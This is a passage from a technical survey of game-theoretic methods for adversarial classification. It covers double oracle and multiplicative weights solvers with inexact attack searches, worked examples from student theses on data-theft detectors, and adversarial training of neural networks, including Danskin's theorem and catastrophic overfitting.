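The exact solver doesn't have to find the maximum. It can instead check whether any input gives the attacker more than the current value by some margin, such as at least 0.1. If one does, the solver returns an attack that can join the list. If none does, the attacker's side of the guarantee is complete. If the solver runs out of time, its best upper bound still gives a weaker guarantee. The final check is often the hardest, because the defence may by then mix many classifiers.

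Sometimes a result can be certified without a bound on the oracle's error. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) studies defenders who try to stop attackers from reaching flags on a map. The attacker chooses from a short list of policies, so its oracle is exact. The defence has too many options to list, so its oracle is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with no bound on its error. The paper therefore describes its results only as approximate empirical equilibria. On a map with 200 locations, the algorithm reduced expected captures from two to zero. No defence can do better than zero, so δ_d doesn't matter in this case.

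The convergence theorems for continuous games by Adam and colleagues and by Kroupa and Votroubek don't cover this schedule, because both proofs require a true best response in every round. In its simplest form, the schedule can fail. An attacker who starts at 1.9 GB against detector A could find 1.99 GB, then 1.999 GB, and so on. Each response is an improvement, so the defender never calls the exact solver and never learns about 6 GB.

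Requiring a minimum improvement η solves this. The algorithm accepts a quickly computed response only if it raises the responding player's payoff by at least η, and otherwise runs an exact search. It stops when exact searches prove that neither player can gain as much as η.

This version always stops if the strategy sets are compact and the utility is continuous. Against the current defence q, no attack on the list is worth more than U(p, q), since otherwise the attacker would have played it in the small game. So a new attack worth at least η more can't be very close to any on the list. If the utility changes by at most L per unit of distance, the new attack is at least η/L away from each of them. Only finitely many points that far apart fit in a bounded region, so the attacker's list stops growing. The same argument applies to the defender. In the example, L is 3, so if η is 0.1, the attacks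 are at least 1/30 GB apart, and at most 241 fit between 0 and 8 GB. This limit grows exponentially with the number of features, although the example needed only three attacks.

### Multiplicative weights

Like the double oracle algorithm, *multiplicative weights* relies on best responses. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, use it to attack a defender who draws one of n known classifiers at random. The classifiers start with equal weights. In each round, the attacker's oracle returns the altered image that does best against the current weights, and the algorithm reduces the weight of each classifier that the image fools. The attacker's final strategy is to pick one of these images at random. Coming within δ of the equilibrium value takes on the order of (ln n)/δ² rounds. If each response falls short of the best by up to δₐ, the final strategy is only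 guaranteed to come within δ + δₐ of that value.

Perdomo and Singer built an exact oracle for linear classifiers. With five classifiers and three classes, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of labels, each corresponding to a convex region of the input space. The oracle can therefore find the smallest change that reaches each region and choose the best change within the limit. The problem is NP-hard for large numbers of classifiers. Their faster oracle uses projected gradient descent on a smooth stand-in for the number of classifiers fooled.

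They tested both oracles on handwritten digits, with the same classifiers and the same limit on the size of a change. The table shows the accuracy of whichever of the five classifiers did best against each attack.

| Attack | Three digits | Two digits |
|---|---|---|
| One exact best response to equal weights | 30% | 34% |
| 30 rounds with the gradient oracle | 52% | 42% |
| 30 rounds with the exact oracle | 16.8% | 15% |

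A single exact response did more damage than 30 rounds of gradient-based ones. A defender who used the gradient oracle would expect the best classifier to get about half of the three-digit images right, but a better attack reduces this to about one in six.

Local maxima can't explain the result for two digits, where the stand-in is convex. The likely cause is the stand-in itself, which rewards the attacker for moving closer to every classifier's boundary, while the true objective counts only the boundaries the attacker crosses. Perdomo and Singer prove that their gradient method works when a single change can fool all the classifiers at once, but they deliberately chose a limit at which this isn't always possible. An oracle can therefore have a large δₐ even when it solves its own optimisation problem exactly.

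Using fast, inexact attacks early and exact ones later suits multiplicative weights less well than the double oracle algorithm. In multiplicative weights, the attacker's final strategy gives every response equal weight, so poor early responses stay in it. The double oracle algorithm solves its small game again at each iteration and can give a poor attack zero probability. Dinh and colleagues combine the two methods by running multiplicative weights on a short list of strategies that grows over time. To save computation, one version adds a best response only when the best strategy on the list falls behind the best possible one by more than a set amount. Checking this condition exactly requires the value of the best response, so this version saves computation only if there is a quick way to bound that value.

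### Solvers that learn their best responses

Recent solvers for continuous games often do not compute global best responses. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) minimises an estimate of exploitability instead. In one version, a neural network learns to predict a good response to any strategy. In another, each player keeps several candidate responses, and the estimate uses whichever does best. Training only the best candidate could leave the others permanently useless, so the method updates all of them and gives higher-ranked ones more weight.

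Using several candidates makes it less likely that all of them miss the highest peak, as random restarts do. But the estimate can never exceed the true exploitability, because the candidates are only some of the possible responses. If every candidate in the example started below 4 GB and climbed to the nearest peak, the estimate for detector A would be 2 instead of 6. The solver minimises this estimate, so it may choose defences whose weaknesses its candidates can't find.

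*Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) gives each player a fixed number of strategies and improves them by gradient steps while adjusting their probabilities. The method therefore needs only a fixed amount of memory and avoids solving a global optimisation problem, which can be intractable in high dimensions. If the utility has jumps, the method can follow the gradient of a smoothed version, but as before, the smoothed version may peak in the wrong place.

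Two methods also rely on local information. As its title indicates, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) represents strategies as mixtures of bell curves and adjusts them by gradient steps. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) guarantees convergence, but only to a point where no player can improve by following their own gradient. The pair of detector A and 2 GB would meet this condition if its bends were slightly smoothed.

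*Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee, an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for certain convex-concave games, but it assumes that both players have best-response oracles. Implementing that oracle is NP-hard for an attacker facing a neural network.

### Equilibria relative to a search procedure

Real attackers don't have perfect oracles either. They have limited time and computing power, and many use the same gradient methods as researchers. A defender who prepares for an attack that nobody can find may accept more false alarms for no benefit. On this view, the right target is an equilibrium between players with realistic abilities.

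In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) define equilibrium relative to a fixed search procedure for each player, such as gradient ascent with a set number of steps and restarts. A pair of mixed strategies is a *resource-bounded equilibrium* if neither player finds an improvement by running their procedure once. If both procedures always come within ε of the best response, the pair is also an ordinary ε-equilibrium. They prove that a version of the double oracle algorithm using these procedures always reaches a resource-bounded equilibrium in finite games, and they conjecture a similar result for continuous games.

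This accurately describes what many computations achieve. Detector A and a transfer of 2 GB form a resource-bounded equilibrium for an attacker who climbs from a small transfer. If all attackers search this way, A is a better defence than the equal mixture of A and B, because A limits them to 2, while the defender loses 2.5 with the mixture.

The case for A depends on the fraction f of attackers who find the best response. Against these attackers, the defender's loss is 6 with A and 4.5 with the mixture. Across all attackers, the expected loss is 2 + 4f for A and 2.5 + 2f for the mixture, so the mixture is better once f exceeds one quarter. A search from a single random starting point between 0 and 8 GB finds the 6 GB peak half the time, so a small change in attackers' methods could push f above one quarter.

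Random restarts also make the definition less clear-cut, because one run may find 6 GB and the next may not. Whether A and 2 GB pass the test then depends on luck. Oliehoek and colleagues use random starts in their experiments, so they continue for a fixed number of rounds rather than stopping after one failed search.

Oliehoek and colleagues also tested their solutions by training new networks of various sizes to exploit them. In their games, a generator produces fake data and a classifier tries to tell it from real data. Even small opponents could exploit a conventionally trained pair of networks, while the mixtures had almost no measured exploitability even against large ones. This is good evidence that a resource-bounded equilibrium can remain hard to exploit for attackers with more resources. But the new opponents also learned by local search, so the results don't rule out a better attack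 of another kind. Oliehoek and colleagues also point out that a player's worst-case payoff need not improve from one round to the next, because an unexplored part of the game can always contain a very damaging response.

Attackers have further advantages in practice. The defender must commit first, and attackers can keep searching for as long as the classifier is in use. Once one attacker finds a good attack, others can copy it without searching. Published defences such as defensive distillation have failed when researchers repaired the attack. A resource-bounded equilibrium is therefore most useful when the defender states the search procedure and adds a certified upper bound on what any other search could find. For detector A, the attacker's utility is 2 under local search from a small transfer, and at most 6 under any search. The defender can use the value of 2 to plan for today's attackers,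 and the bound of 6 will still hold if their methods improve.

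## An experiment with both kinds of search in the double oracle algorithm

Detector A in the previous section was invented, but Šilhavý's thesis shows similar failures in real computations. Šilhavý runs the double oracle algorithm on small classification games whose exact values are known, so a large enough error in the attacker's search shows up as a wrong value. For one of these games, the thesis also compares basin-hopping, a random global search, with gradient-based search from a grid. Neither method can prove that its answer is optimal, so proving optimality requires a separate calculation of the game's value.

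### The games and their exact values

The attacker chooses a point with one, two or three features, each between 0 and 10. The reward also ranges from 0 to 10 and has one of three shapes.

- **Linear.** The reward is the average of the features, and the benign points cluster at the low end.
- **One peak.** The reward is highest in the middle of the space, and clusters of benign points partly surround it.
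- **Two peaks.** The reward has two peaks on the diagonal, and the benign points lie between them.

The defender trains decision trees up to nine levels deep, support vector machines with polynomial boundaries of degree up to nine, or neural networks with one hidden layer of up to 20 units. Each classifier outputs yes or no. The defender can use any mixture of them that flags at most 1 per cent of benign points on average. A run stops when new responses improve on the listed ones by less than 0.05, which is 0.5 per cent of the maximum reward.

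To calculate the exact value, Šilhavý lets the defender use any classifier. Such a defender can flag every point that isn't benign without causing a false alarm, so only the benign points matter. Šilhavý then uses a linear program to find how often to flag each of them, minimising the attacker's best result within the 1 per cent limit. This applies the first section's formula for the ideal detector to a finite set of benign points.

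The linear game with one feature can be solved by hand. It has ten benign points, so a limit of 1 per cent on average lets the defender flag one of them 10 per cent of the time. The one with the highest reward is at 1.5512. Flagging it that often leaves the attacker with 0.9 × 1.5512 = 1.396, the value Šilhavý reports.

The linear program took only about a second with five features and 750 benign points. But the detector it produces is useless in practice, because it would flag almost any benign event that was not in the training data. No mixture of trees or networks that respects the limit can hold the attacker below the linear program's value, so that value is a benchmark for the other methods.

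### Comparing the attacker's search methods

Šilhavý tried three search methods in the linear game with two features, against support vector machines of degree two. The first was basin-hopping alone. The second ran basin-hopping from the best points of a grid with 100 values per feature. The third ran L-BFGS-B, the local method described earlier, from the best grid points. The third method was the fastest because L-BFGS-B needs fewer evaluations of the utility than basin-hopping.

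To measure how much accuracy the last method loses for its speed, Šilhavý compared its results with those of grid-based basin-hopping and recorded the largest error in each run. These errors averaged 0.0482, and the worst was 0.0635. Šilhavý calls them negligible because they are below 1 per cent of the maximum reward of 10, and uses the grid with L-BFGS-B in all later experiments.

| Compared with | Size | Mean largest error | Worst error |
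|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum reward | 10 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Value of this game | 2.003 | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Stopping tolerance | 0.05 | 96% | 127% |

The errors look less negligible beside the other two numbers. The attacker never gets close to 10 in this game, and the worst error, 0.0635, is larger than the improvement of 0.05 that the algorithm needs to continue. If such an error occurred in the last round, the attacker could gain up to 0.05 + 0.0635 = 0.1135 by switching, or 5.7 per cent of the game's value.

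The errors did little harm here. In the main experiments on this game, support vector machines of degree four and above reached 2.003, the exact value to three decimals. A bigger problem is that basin-hopping isn't guaranteed to find the optimum either, so the comparison can't detect an attack that both methods miss.

### A gap that the search missed

The narrow gap in a decision tree, described earlier, shows how much a missed attack can matter. It appeared in the linear game with one feature, where the exact value is 1.396. The defender used trees of depth three, and the attacker searched with L-BFGS-B from a grid. The problem began when the attacks approached the highest benign point, at 1.5512166.

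1. The search found an attack at 1.55124279, just above the benign point.
2. The defender trained a tree that separated the two, with a cut at 1.55122995. The best response was now just below this cut.
3. The search missed it and returned 1.55121551, just below the benign point.
4. The next tree had to flag attacks on both sides of the benign point without flagging the point itself, so it left the gap, about 0.000013 wide, around that point. The best attack was now inside the gap, where the search could not find it.

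Within the algorithm, the tree in step 4 appeared excellent because it flagged every attack on the list and no benign points. The defender could therefore use it as often as they liked. The run lasted 169 rounds and ended at a value of 1.052, about 25 per cent below the true value.

By the definition of the exact value, every defence within the false-positive limit leaves at least one benign point worth 1.396 or more to an attacker who copies it. That is about 33 per cent more than the 1.052 that the algorithm reported.

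This error grew much larger than any in the comparison of search methods because the defender trains against the attacks that the search finds. If the search misses a classifier's weakness, the algorithm treats that classifier as strong and gives it more weight. Ordinary tree training produced the gap in a game with a single feature, whereas the hidden attacks in SoundnessBench were designed to defeat the search.

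With the benign points added to the attacker's candidates, the same game took 41 rounds and ended at 1.39609, exactly the true value. The thesis reports that similar errors appeared in other experiments and that this change fixed them permanently.

The repair should work in general because, whatever the defence, some benign point is worth at least the exact value, and an attacker who checks every benign point will find it. The algorithm then can't stop at a value more than 0.05 below the exact one. The search is still not exact, because the attacker may miss a better attack elsewhere, for example where a weak classifier fails to flag a high-reward region.

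### Telling two kinds of error apart

The exact value helps to separate the defender's errors from the attacker's. A defender whose classifiers are too simple or badly trained can't limit the attacker to the exact value, so the computed value is above it. A missed attack lowers the computed value and makes the defence look better than it is. For each game, the table gives the computed value closest to the exact one over all the depths, degrees and network sizes that Šilhavý tried.

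| Reward | Features | Exact value | Trees | Support vector machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1.396 | 1.396 | 1.396 | 1.503 |
| Linear | 2 | 2.003 | 2.003 | 2.003 | 2.376 |
| Linear | 3 | 1.842 | 1.842 | 1.842 | 3.536 |
| One peak | 1 | 7.119 | 7.119 | 7.119 | 7.644 |
| One peak | 2 | 6.224 | 6.224 | 6.318 | 6.835 |
| One peak | 3 | 5.958 | 6.111 | not reported | 9.741 |
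| Two peaks | 1 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.791 | 1.765 |
| Two peaks | 2 | 0.921 | 1.191 | 0.921 | 4.598 |
| Two peaks | 3 | 0.871 | 8.692 | 0.868 | 8.610 |

Most of the errors are on the defender's side. In the linear game with three features, trees of depth one gave a value of 3.163, trees of depth four gave 1.993, and trees of depth six reached the exact value of 1.842. Trees did worst in the two-peak games, which need a diagonal boundary. Each cut in a tree uses only one feature, so a diagonal boundary takes many small steps. A support vector machine can draw it directly, and degree two was enough with two features.

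In the two-peak game with one feature, every tree of depth two or more ended at a value of 0.832, so depth doesn't explain that value. The highest-reward benign point is worth 0.832, and the training procedure gave each benign point a weight of 1. Flagging that point to catch an attack worth 0.832 would have raised the training error, so no tree did it. When Šilhavý cut the weights to one divided by the number of benign points, the value fell to 0.792, close to the exact 0.791. If the weights are too low, the trained classifiers flag so many benign points that the defender can hardly use them.

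Two other choices also left the defender too weak. The first was to have the players take turns. In the two-peak game with two features, the algorithm then stopped after eight rounds at a value of 5.0, because each new classifier responded only to the latest attack. When both players responded in every round, it reached the exact value after 104 rounds. The second choice was to have the defender accept the first classifier that beat the existing ones. Such a classifier could catch every listed attack by flagging a whole cluster of benign points, and in one case the value stayed near 10.

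Only one of the 190 completed runs in Šilhavý's tables ended clearly below the exact value. That run, on the two-peak game with three features and support vector machines of degree two, ended at 0.751 instead of 0.871. With an exact search for the attacker, it could not have stopped below about 0.82, the exact value minus the tolerance. With degree three, the result was 0.868, which is within the tolerance.

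The thesis doesn't comment on this entry, and it is hard to explain. Some benign point must have been worth at least 0.871 against the final mixture, and the attacker's candidates were supposed to include the benign points. Either the search in this run did not consider them all, or there was another error, perhaps in the false-positive calculation or the table.

The other 189 runs could still contain missed attacks, because the test proves that an attack is missing only when the computed value is below the exact one. If weak classifiers raise the computed value by 0.5 and a missed attack lowers it by 0.2, the result is still 0.3 too high and looks like a problem with the classifiers alone. This matters most for neural networks, whose values were all above the exact ones, often by a wide margin.

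### Running time and the size of the mixtures

The attacker's search quickly became the bottleneck as features were added. The grid has 100 points with one feature, 10,000 with two and a million with three, and the algorithm runs each new classifier on all of them. In the linear game with three features, trees of depth five needed 401 rounds, or about 400 million classifications for the grid alone. A fourth feature would multiply the work per round by 100.

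Each run was limited to 24 hours. All the runs with one feature finished, but 10 with two features and 16 with three did not. Training was partly responsible, especially for neural networks, which took nearly as long to train as the attacker's search took. Šilhavý suspects that the Python code also caused much of the slowness, but concludes that the algorithm as implemented can handle only games with fewer than four features.

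The defender's mixtures add to the computation, because each evaluation of the utility runs every classifier in them. These mixtures usually contained tens or hundreds of classifiers, while the attacker mostly used fewer than ten points, and only one in almost half of the experiments. Many of the classifiers were redundant, because another one on the list did at least as well against every attack. Šilhavý suggested removing the redundant classifiers during the run but did not test it.

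In the linear game with one feature, the defender's mixture needs only two thresholds. The defender applies a threshold just above the highest benign point to 90 per cent of events and a threshold of 1.396 to the rest.

### A false equilibrium in a related game

*Strategic Games in Adversarial Classification Problems* (Kasl, 2020), a bachelor's thesis from the same university, applied the double oracle algorithm to a game that Sarath Yasodharan and Patrick Loiseau had proposed a year earlier. The defender watches a user take n actions, each of which either looks suspicious or doesn't, and flags the user if the number of suspicious actions reaches a threshold. An ordinary user's actions look suspicious half the time. An attacker's look suspicious at a rate q, which the attacker chooses between 0.7 and 0.9. The attacker's utility is the probability of escaping minus a penalty of |0.8 − q|,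 which is zero at q = 0.8. The defender wants to avoid both missed attacks and false alarms.

Each player chooses a single number, so Kasl could use standard numerical optimisers from SciPy as oracles. The algorithm usually stopped within five rounds and almost always within fifteen. The optimisers occasionally failed with a numerical error, depending on the random starting strategies. For n = 150, the algorithm settled on a rate of 0.8 and a threshold of 99.4. With the numerical precision set to its maximum, it took almost ten times as long and gave a threshold of 99.375. Both thresholds flag the same users because the number of suspicious actions is always whole.

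Kasl concludes that the algorithm finds the correct solution, but a calculation with the binomial distribution shows that this pair is not an equilibrium. Against a threshold of 99.4, an attacker escapes detection if 99 or fewer of 150 actions are suspicious.

| Attacker's rate q | Probability of escape | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
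| 0.80 | below 0.001 | 0 | about 0 |

The attacker's utility is higher at 0.7 than at 0.8. It has a local maximum at 0.8 and a higher one at the edge of the allowed range, with a dip in between. Kasl noticed that the utility rises again at low rates, but expected the optimiser, a bounded version of Brent's method, to handle several optima. The method is local, however, and on this function it converges to 0.8.

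Kasl ran the algorithm 100 times from random starting strategies at each of five levels of precision. These repeated runs did not reveal the problem, because the oracle has the same error in every run. Evaluating the utility at eleven evenly spaced rates would have revealed it. The error also affects Kasl's estimates of how often the detector fails, since every simulated attacker used a rate of 0.8. At n = 150, these attackers almost never escape, but one who used 0.7 would escape about one time in six.

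The problem goes away with more actions. At n = 250, the probability of escape at a rate of 0.7 falls just below the cost of 0.1, so 0.8 is the best response. This agrees with Yasodharan and Loiseau's theorem that the attacker's equilibrium strategy approaches the rate with the lowest cost as n grows.

Kasl also solved a version that limits false alarms to 10 per cent. In that version the attacker moved to 0.8 at much smaller values of n than in the original paper, and Kasl could not explain why. A likely reason is that the program did not enforce the limit. When n is 150, an ordinary user takes about 75 suspicious actions, and meeting the limit requires a threshold of at least 84. The reported threshold was close to a third of n, or about 50, which would flag almost everyone. With a threshold that low, the attacker has almost no chance of escaping whatever rate it chooses, so the rate with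 the lowest cost is best.

When Kasl wrote, nobody had proved that the double oracle algorithm converges in continuous games. Adam and colleagues published a proof a few months later, but it assumes globally optimal responses, which Kasl's oracle did not supply.

### Later work and higher dimensions

No peer-reviewed study appears to have repeated Šilhavý's comparison of search methods. The closest follow-up is Skoumal's *Combining verification methods and adversarial sample generation with game-theoretic frameworks*, another master's thesis with the same supervisor. Skoumal adapted attacks and verification methods for neural networks to serve as oracles, and found that projected gradient descent made the double oracle algorithm much faster, although another bottleneck then appeared. *Convergence of Double Oracle Algorithm*, a bachelor's thesis, analyses what happens when the players' responses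 are good but not the best. Šepák's *Adversarial machine learning and game theory* applies the algorithm to detecting data theft.

Šilhavý's measured errors and running times are weak evidence about detectors with more features. A grid with 100 values per feature is already impractical with five features, and a coarser grid could miss more attacks between its points. The classifiers also gave yes-or-no answers, so the gradient contained no information about detection. An attacker who can use a neural network's continuous score, as Skoumal's attacker presumably could, does get that information and may do better in many dimensions than these results suggest.

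The missed gap was 0.000013 wide in one feature, and a gap that narrow in each of ten features would be far harder to find. Classifiers with more features also have more places where such gaps could form, and the defender's training will keep favouring classifiers whose weak points the search misses.

Checking the result against an exact value works with any number of features, because the linear program grows only with the number of benign points. Adding the benign points to the attacker's candidates also works with any number of features. Both methods require a detector that observes the attacker's point directly, so neither applies to the earlier Dropbox example. A defender there would need a certified upper bound on the attacker's utility to know whether the search had missed a better attack.

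## Training one classifier against an approximate attacker

Šilhavý's mixtures often contained hundreds of classifiers, all of which must run each time the attacker evaluates an attack. A defender can avoid this by keeping a single classifier, usually a neural network, and adjusting its weights. In each round, the defender searches for the best attack on the current network, then changes the weights slightly to make that attack less successful. This is adversarial training, which earlier sections mentioned as a way to make image classifiers more robust. It needs far less memory than a growing list of classifiers but relies just as much on the search, because the attack found in each round determines which way the weights move.

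### Danskin's theorem

Let u(x, θ) be the attacker's utility from attack x when the network has weights θ. The defender wants to minimise the worst case,

F(θ) = max over x of u(x, θ).

The best attack changes with the weights, so the slope of F looks hard to compute. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives a formula. If the possible attacks form a closed and bounded set, and u and its gradient with respect to θ are continuous, then the slope of F in a direction d is

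max over x* of ∇_θ u(x*, θ)·d,

where x* ranges over all the best responses to θ. If there is only one best response, the gradient of F is simply ∇_θ u(x*, θ). The defender can therefore find the best attack, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary gradient step. This works because the attack is already at a maximum, so a small change in it has almost no effect on its utility.

The two detectors from the double oracle example show what happens when the search is only local. Detector A ignores transfers close to 6 GB, the size of the nightly backup, and detector B flags them. Suppose a single detector outputs (1 − q) times A's output plus q times B's, where q is its only weight and lies between 0 and 1. Including the penalty for false alarms, a transfer of 2 GB is worth 2 + q to the attacker, 6 GB is worth 6 − 3q, and 8 GB is worth 4 + q. The defender's worst case is lowest, at 4.5, when q = 0.5.

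At q = 0.25, the attacker's best response is to transfer 6 GB, which gives a utility of 5.25 with a slope of −3 in q. A gradient step of size 0.05 therefore raises q to 0.4 and lowers the worst case to 4.8. But a search that climbs from a small transfer returns 2 GB, where the slope is +1, so the same step size lowers q to 0.2. The measured utility falls from 2.25 to 2.2, while the true worst case rises from 5.25 to 5.4. If training continues this way, it ends at q = 0, where the measured utility is 2 and the true worst case is 6.

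Mądry and colleagues defend the use of local maxima on the grounds that each one is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the training step reduces the worst case within that region. In the example, training does reduce the worst case among transfers below 4 GB, but the attacker isn't limited to those transfers. A poor attack can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case where the gradient at a suboptimal attack is zero, so the weights never change.

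### Tied best responses

Even an exact search can lead to a training step that doesn't lower the worst-case loss if several attacks are equally good. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any single best response, if nonzero, gives a direction that lowers this loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

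One of them, Cevher (2023), teaches a very short version in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. The attacker picks δ between −1 and 1 and receives θδ, so the worst case is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a best response. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so a gradient descent step makes θ negative and increases the worst case.

That example starts at the minimum, where no step could help, but ties can also cause problems where a good step exists. Suppose the network has two weights, a and b, both zero. Attack P is worth 5 + a + 2b and attack Q is worth 5 + a − b, so they tie at 5. The table shows the effect of a gradient step of size 0.1.

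| Gradient used | New a and b | P | Q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P only | −0.1, −0.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Q only | −0.1, 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| One third P, two thirds Q | −0.1, 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Responding to either attack alone makes the worst case worse, and a smaller step only makes it worse by less. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, works like the last row. It collects the gradients from several attacks and finds the weighted average that gives the steepest descent, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

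On colour photographs, this method was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early in training. But Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still does better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common design, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

It may matter more for detectors of data theft. Against the ideal detector from the first section, every attack with a high enough reward has the same utility. As training gets closer to this detector, more attacks have nearly the same utility.

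### Guarantees with an approximate search

Ties do less harm when u is convex in θ for every fixed attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the version of Danskin's theorem for this case, under which the gradient at any best response is a *subgradient* of F. A step against a subgradient may raise F, but a small enough one always brings θ closer to the minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, but the convex version still applies to a defender who keeps several classifiers fixed and adjusts only the probability of using each, because the attacker's utility is linear in those probabilities.

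Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove a guarantee for this setting. Their defender starts with equal probabilities for L classifiers. In each round, an oracle returns an attack on the current mixture. The defender lowers each classifier's probability in proportion to its average loss under that attack, then projects the result back onto the valid probabilities. If no loss exceeds M, the best mixture found in T rounds has a worst-case loss within

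2δ + 2M√L/√T

of the optimum. Here δ is the oracle's error. Each classifier's average loss under the oracle's attack must be within δ of its loss under a true best response.

With five classifiers and losses between 0 and 1, reducing the second term to 0.01 takes 200,000 rounds. The 2δ term remains however long training lasts. Finding the best of the T mixtures would itself require an accurate search, but the defender can use their average, which satisfies the same bound. The same kind of proof also works under a weaker condition on the oracle, with δ in place of 2δ, if its attack comes within δ of the mixture's highest average loss.

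The guarantee doesn't cover training the classifiers themselves. When Meunier and colleagues trained up to four image networks together against PGD, robust accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took twelve times as long.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, obtain a different guarantee by never discarding an attack. Their defender trains a classifier, searches for the best way to disguise each malicious training event, adds any new attacks to the training data, and repeats these steps until the search finds nothing new. The training data then contain every attack that the search returns against the final classifier. The training loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss that this attacker can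 cause, because it includes the loss on those attacks and its other terms are never negative.

The bound fails if real attackers search better than the oracle, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They extend it to a local search that improves one randomly chosen feature at a time and restarts from several random points. Suppose there are B malicious events and each search misses the best response with probability s. If the loss counts misclassified events, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − p after adding

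m + (ℓ + √(ℓ² + 8mℓ))/2, where m = Bs and ℓ = ln(1/p).

With 1,000 malicious events, s = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the formula adds about 19 events, which a defender could accept. With the utility from the ten-channel example, 100 restarts miss the best attack 90.7 per cent of the time. The formula then adds 982 events out of 1,000, so the bound is almost worthless.

The defender can't calculate s without knowing the true best responses. Li and colleagues found that s fell quickly towards zero as they added restarts, for a range of learning algorithms. But s depends on the classifier, and training favours classifiers whose weak points the search misses, as in Šilhavý's experiments. Stopping when the search finds nothing new has a similar effect, because training is more likely to stop in a round where the search fails.

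On spam filtering with 30 yes-or-no features, retraining did nearly as well as an exact method, a mixed-integer program that minimises the adversarial loss directly, and took much less time. Retraining usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. It also ran on problems with 2,000 features, while the exact method can handle only 10 to 30.

### Training on one-step attacks

Searching for an attack in every round takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have trained networks against the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Hamm and Mehra tested this on handwritten digits by repeatedly attacking the current network and retraining it on a mixture of clean and newly attacked images. The table gives error rates when the attacker can shift each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attack network is a neural network trained to produce altered images that fool the classifier.

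| Training | One-step attack on the original network | New one-step attack | Attack network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 98.3% | 100% |
| One round | 1.5% | 89.2% | 100% |
| 80 rounds | 35.2% | 4.3% | 88.7% |
| Anticipating the next one-step attack | 6.2% | 3.6% | 100% |

One round of retraining almost eliminated errors on the old attack images, but not on new ones made by the same method. After 80 rounds, new one-step attacks mostly failed, but the network again misclassified about a third of the old attack images. Li and colleagues' method would have kept those images in the training data. For the last row, Hamm and Mehra added a penalty on the steepness of the loss to account for how a one-step attack changes when the weights change. This gave the best protection against one-step attacks but none against the attack network.

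Alternating between attack and defence can fail even when both responses are exact. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that this alternating training may never converge for a simple linear classifier, although the game has a unique and robust equilibrium.

Training on one-step attacks can also collapse suddenly, which researchers call *catastrophic overfitting*. In one of Cevher's examples, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from a peak of 42.6 per cent to 1.5 per cent by the end of training. Accuracy under the one-step attack was then 94 per cent, higher than the 75 per cent on unaltered images.

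*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse partly to the fixed step size. If every training attack moves exactly 8/255 along the gradient's sign, the network can lower its loss at that distance without lowering it closer to the image. One collapsed network did well against steps of 6/255 but badly against steps of 2/255. The smaller steps were therefore the better attack, but training never included them.

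They also propose comparing the direction of the loss gradient before and after the attack, since a large difference warns that the one-step search is failing. When the loss is nearly linear around an image, the two directions are similar and one step is close to a best response. Training already computes both gradients, so the comparison adds almost no computation. In one run, the similarity began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under the one-step attack. SORA uses this comparison to adjust the step size, and Teymourian and colleagues report that doing so consistently prevented the collapse.

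Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that the training loss is a poor warning sign of catastrophic overfitting. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent within a single pass through the training data, but a running average of the weights was still robust. Along the straight line from that average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5 per cent, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. Gradient steps on that loss therefore do almost nothing to move the weights back towards the average.

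Pan's remedy is to measure accuracy under ten-step PGD after each pass, and to reset the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. Half of the runs of Pan's method on ten-class photographs collapsed without this check, and none did with it. As in the double oracle algorithm, the defender can use a fast search in most rounds if a better one checks the result. But ten-step PGD is also a local search, so the check can't detect a weakness that PGD misses.

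### How much a better search helps

Once training no longer collapses, a more accurate search seems to bring only modest gains. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, Pan's method reached 27.15 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.25 percentage points above a standard method that trains on multi-step attacks, and used about half the computation.

Cevher reports results for BETA, a training method whose attack tries each wrong class in turn and maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. Increasing the attack from 5 to 20 steps raised final accuracy under Auto-PGD from 41.0 to 45.3 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.7 to 81.7 per cent.

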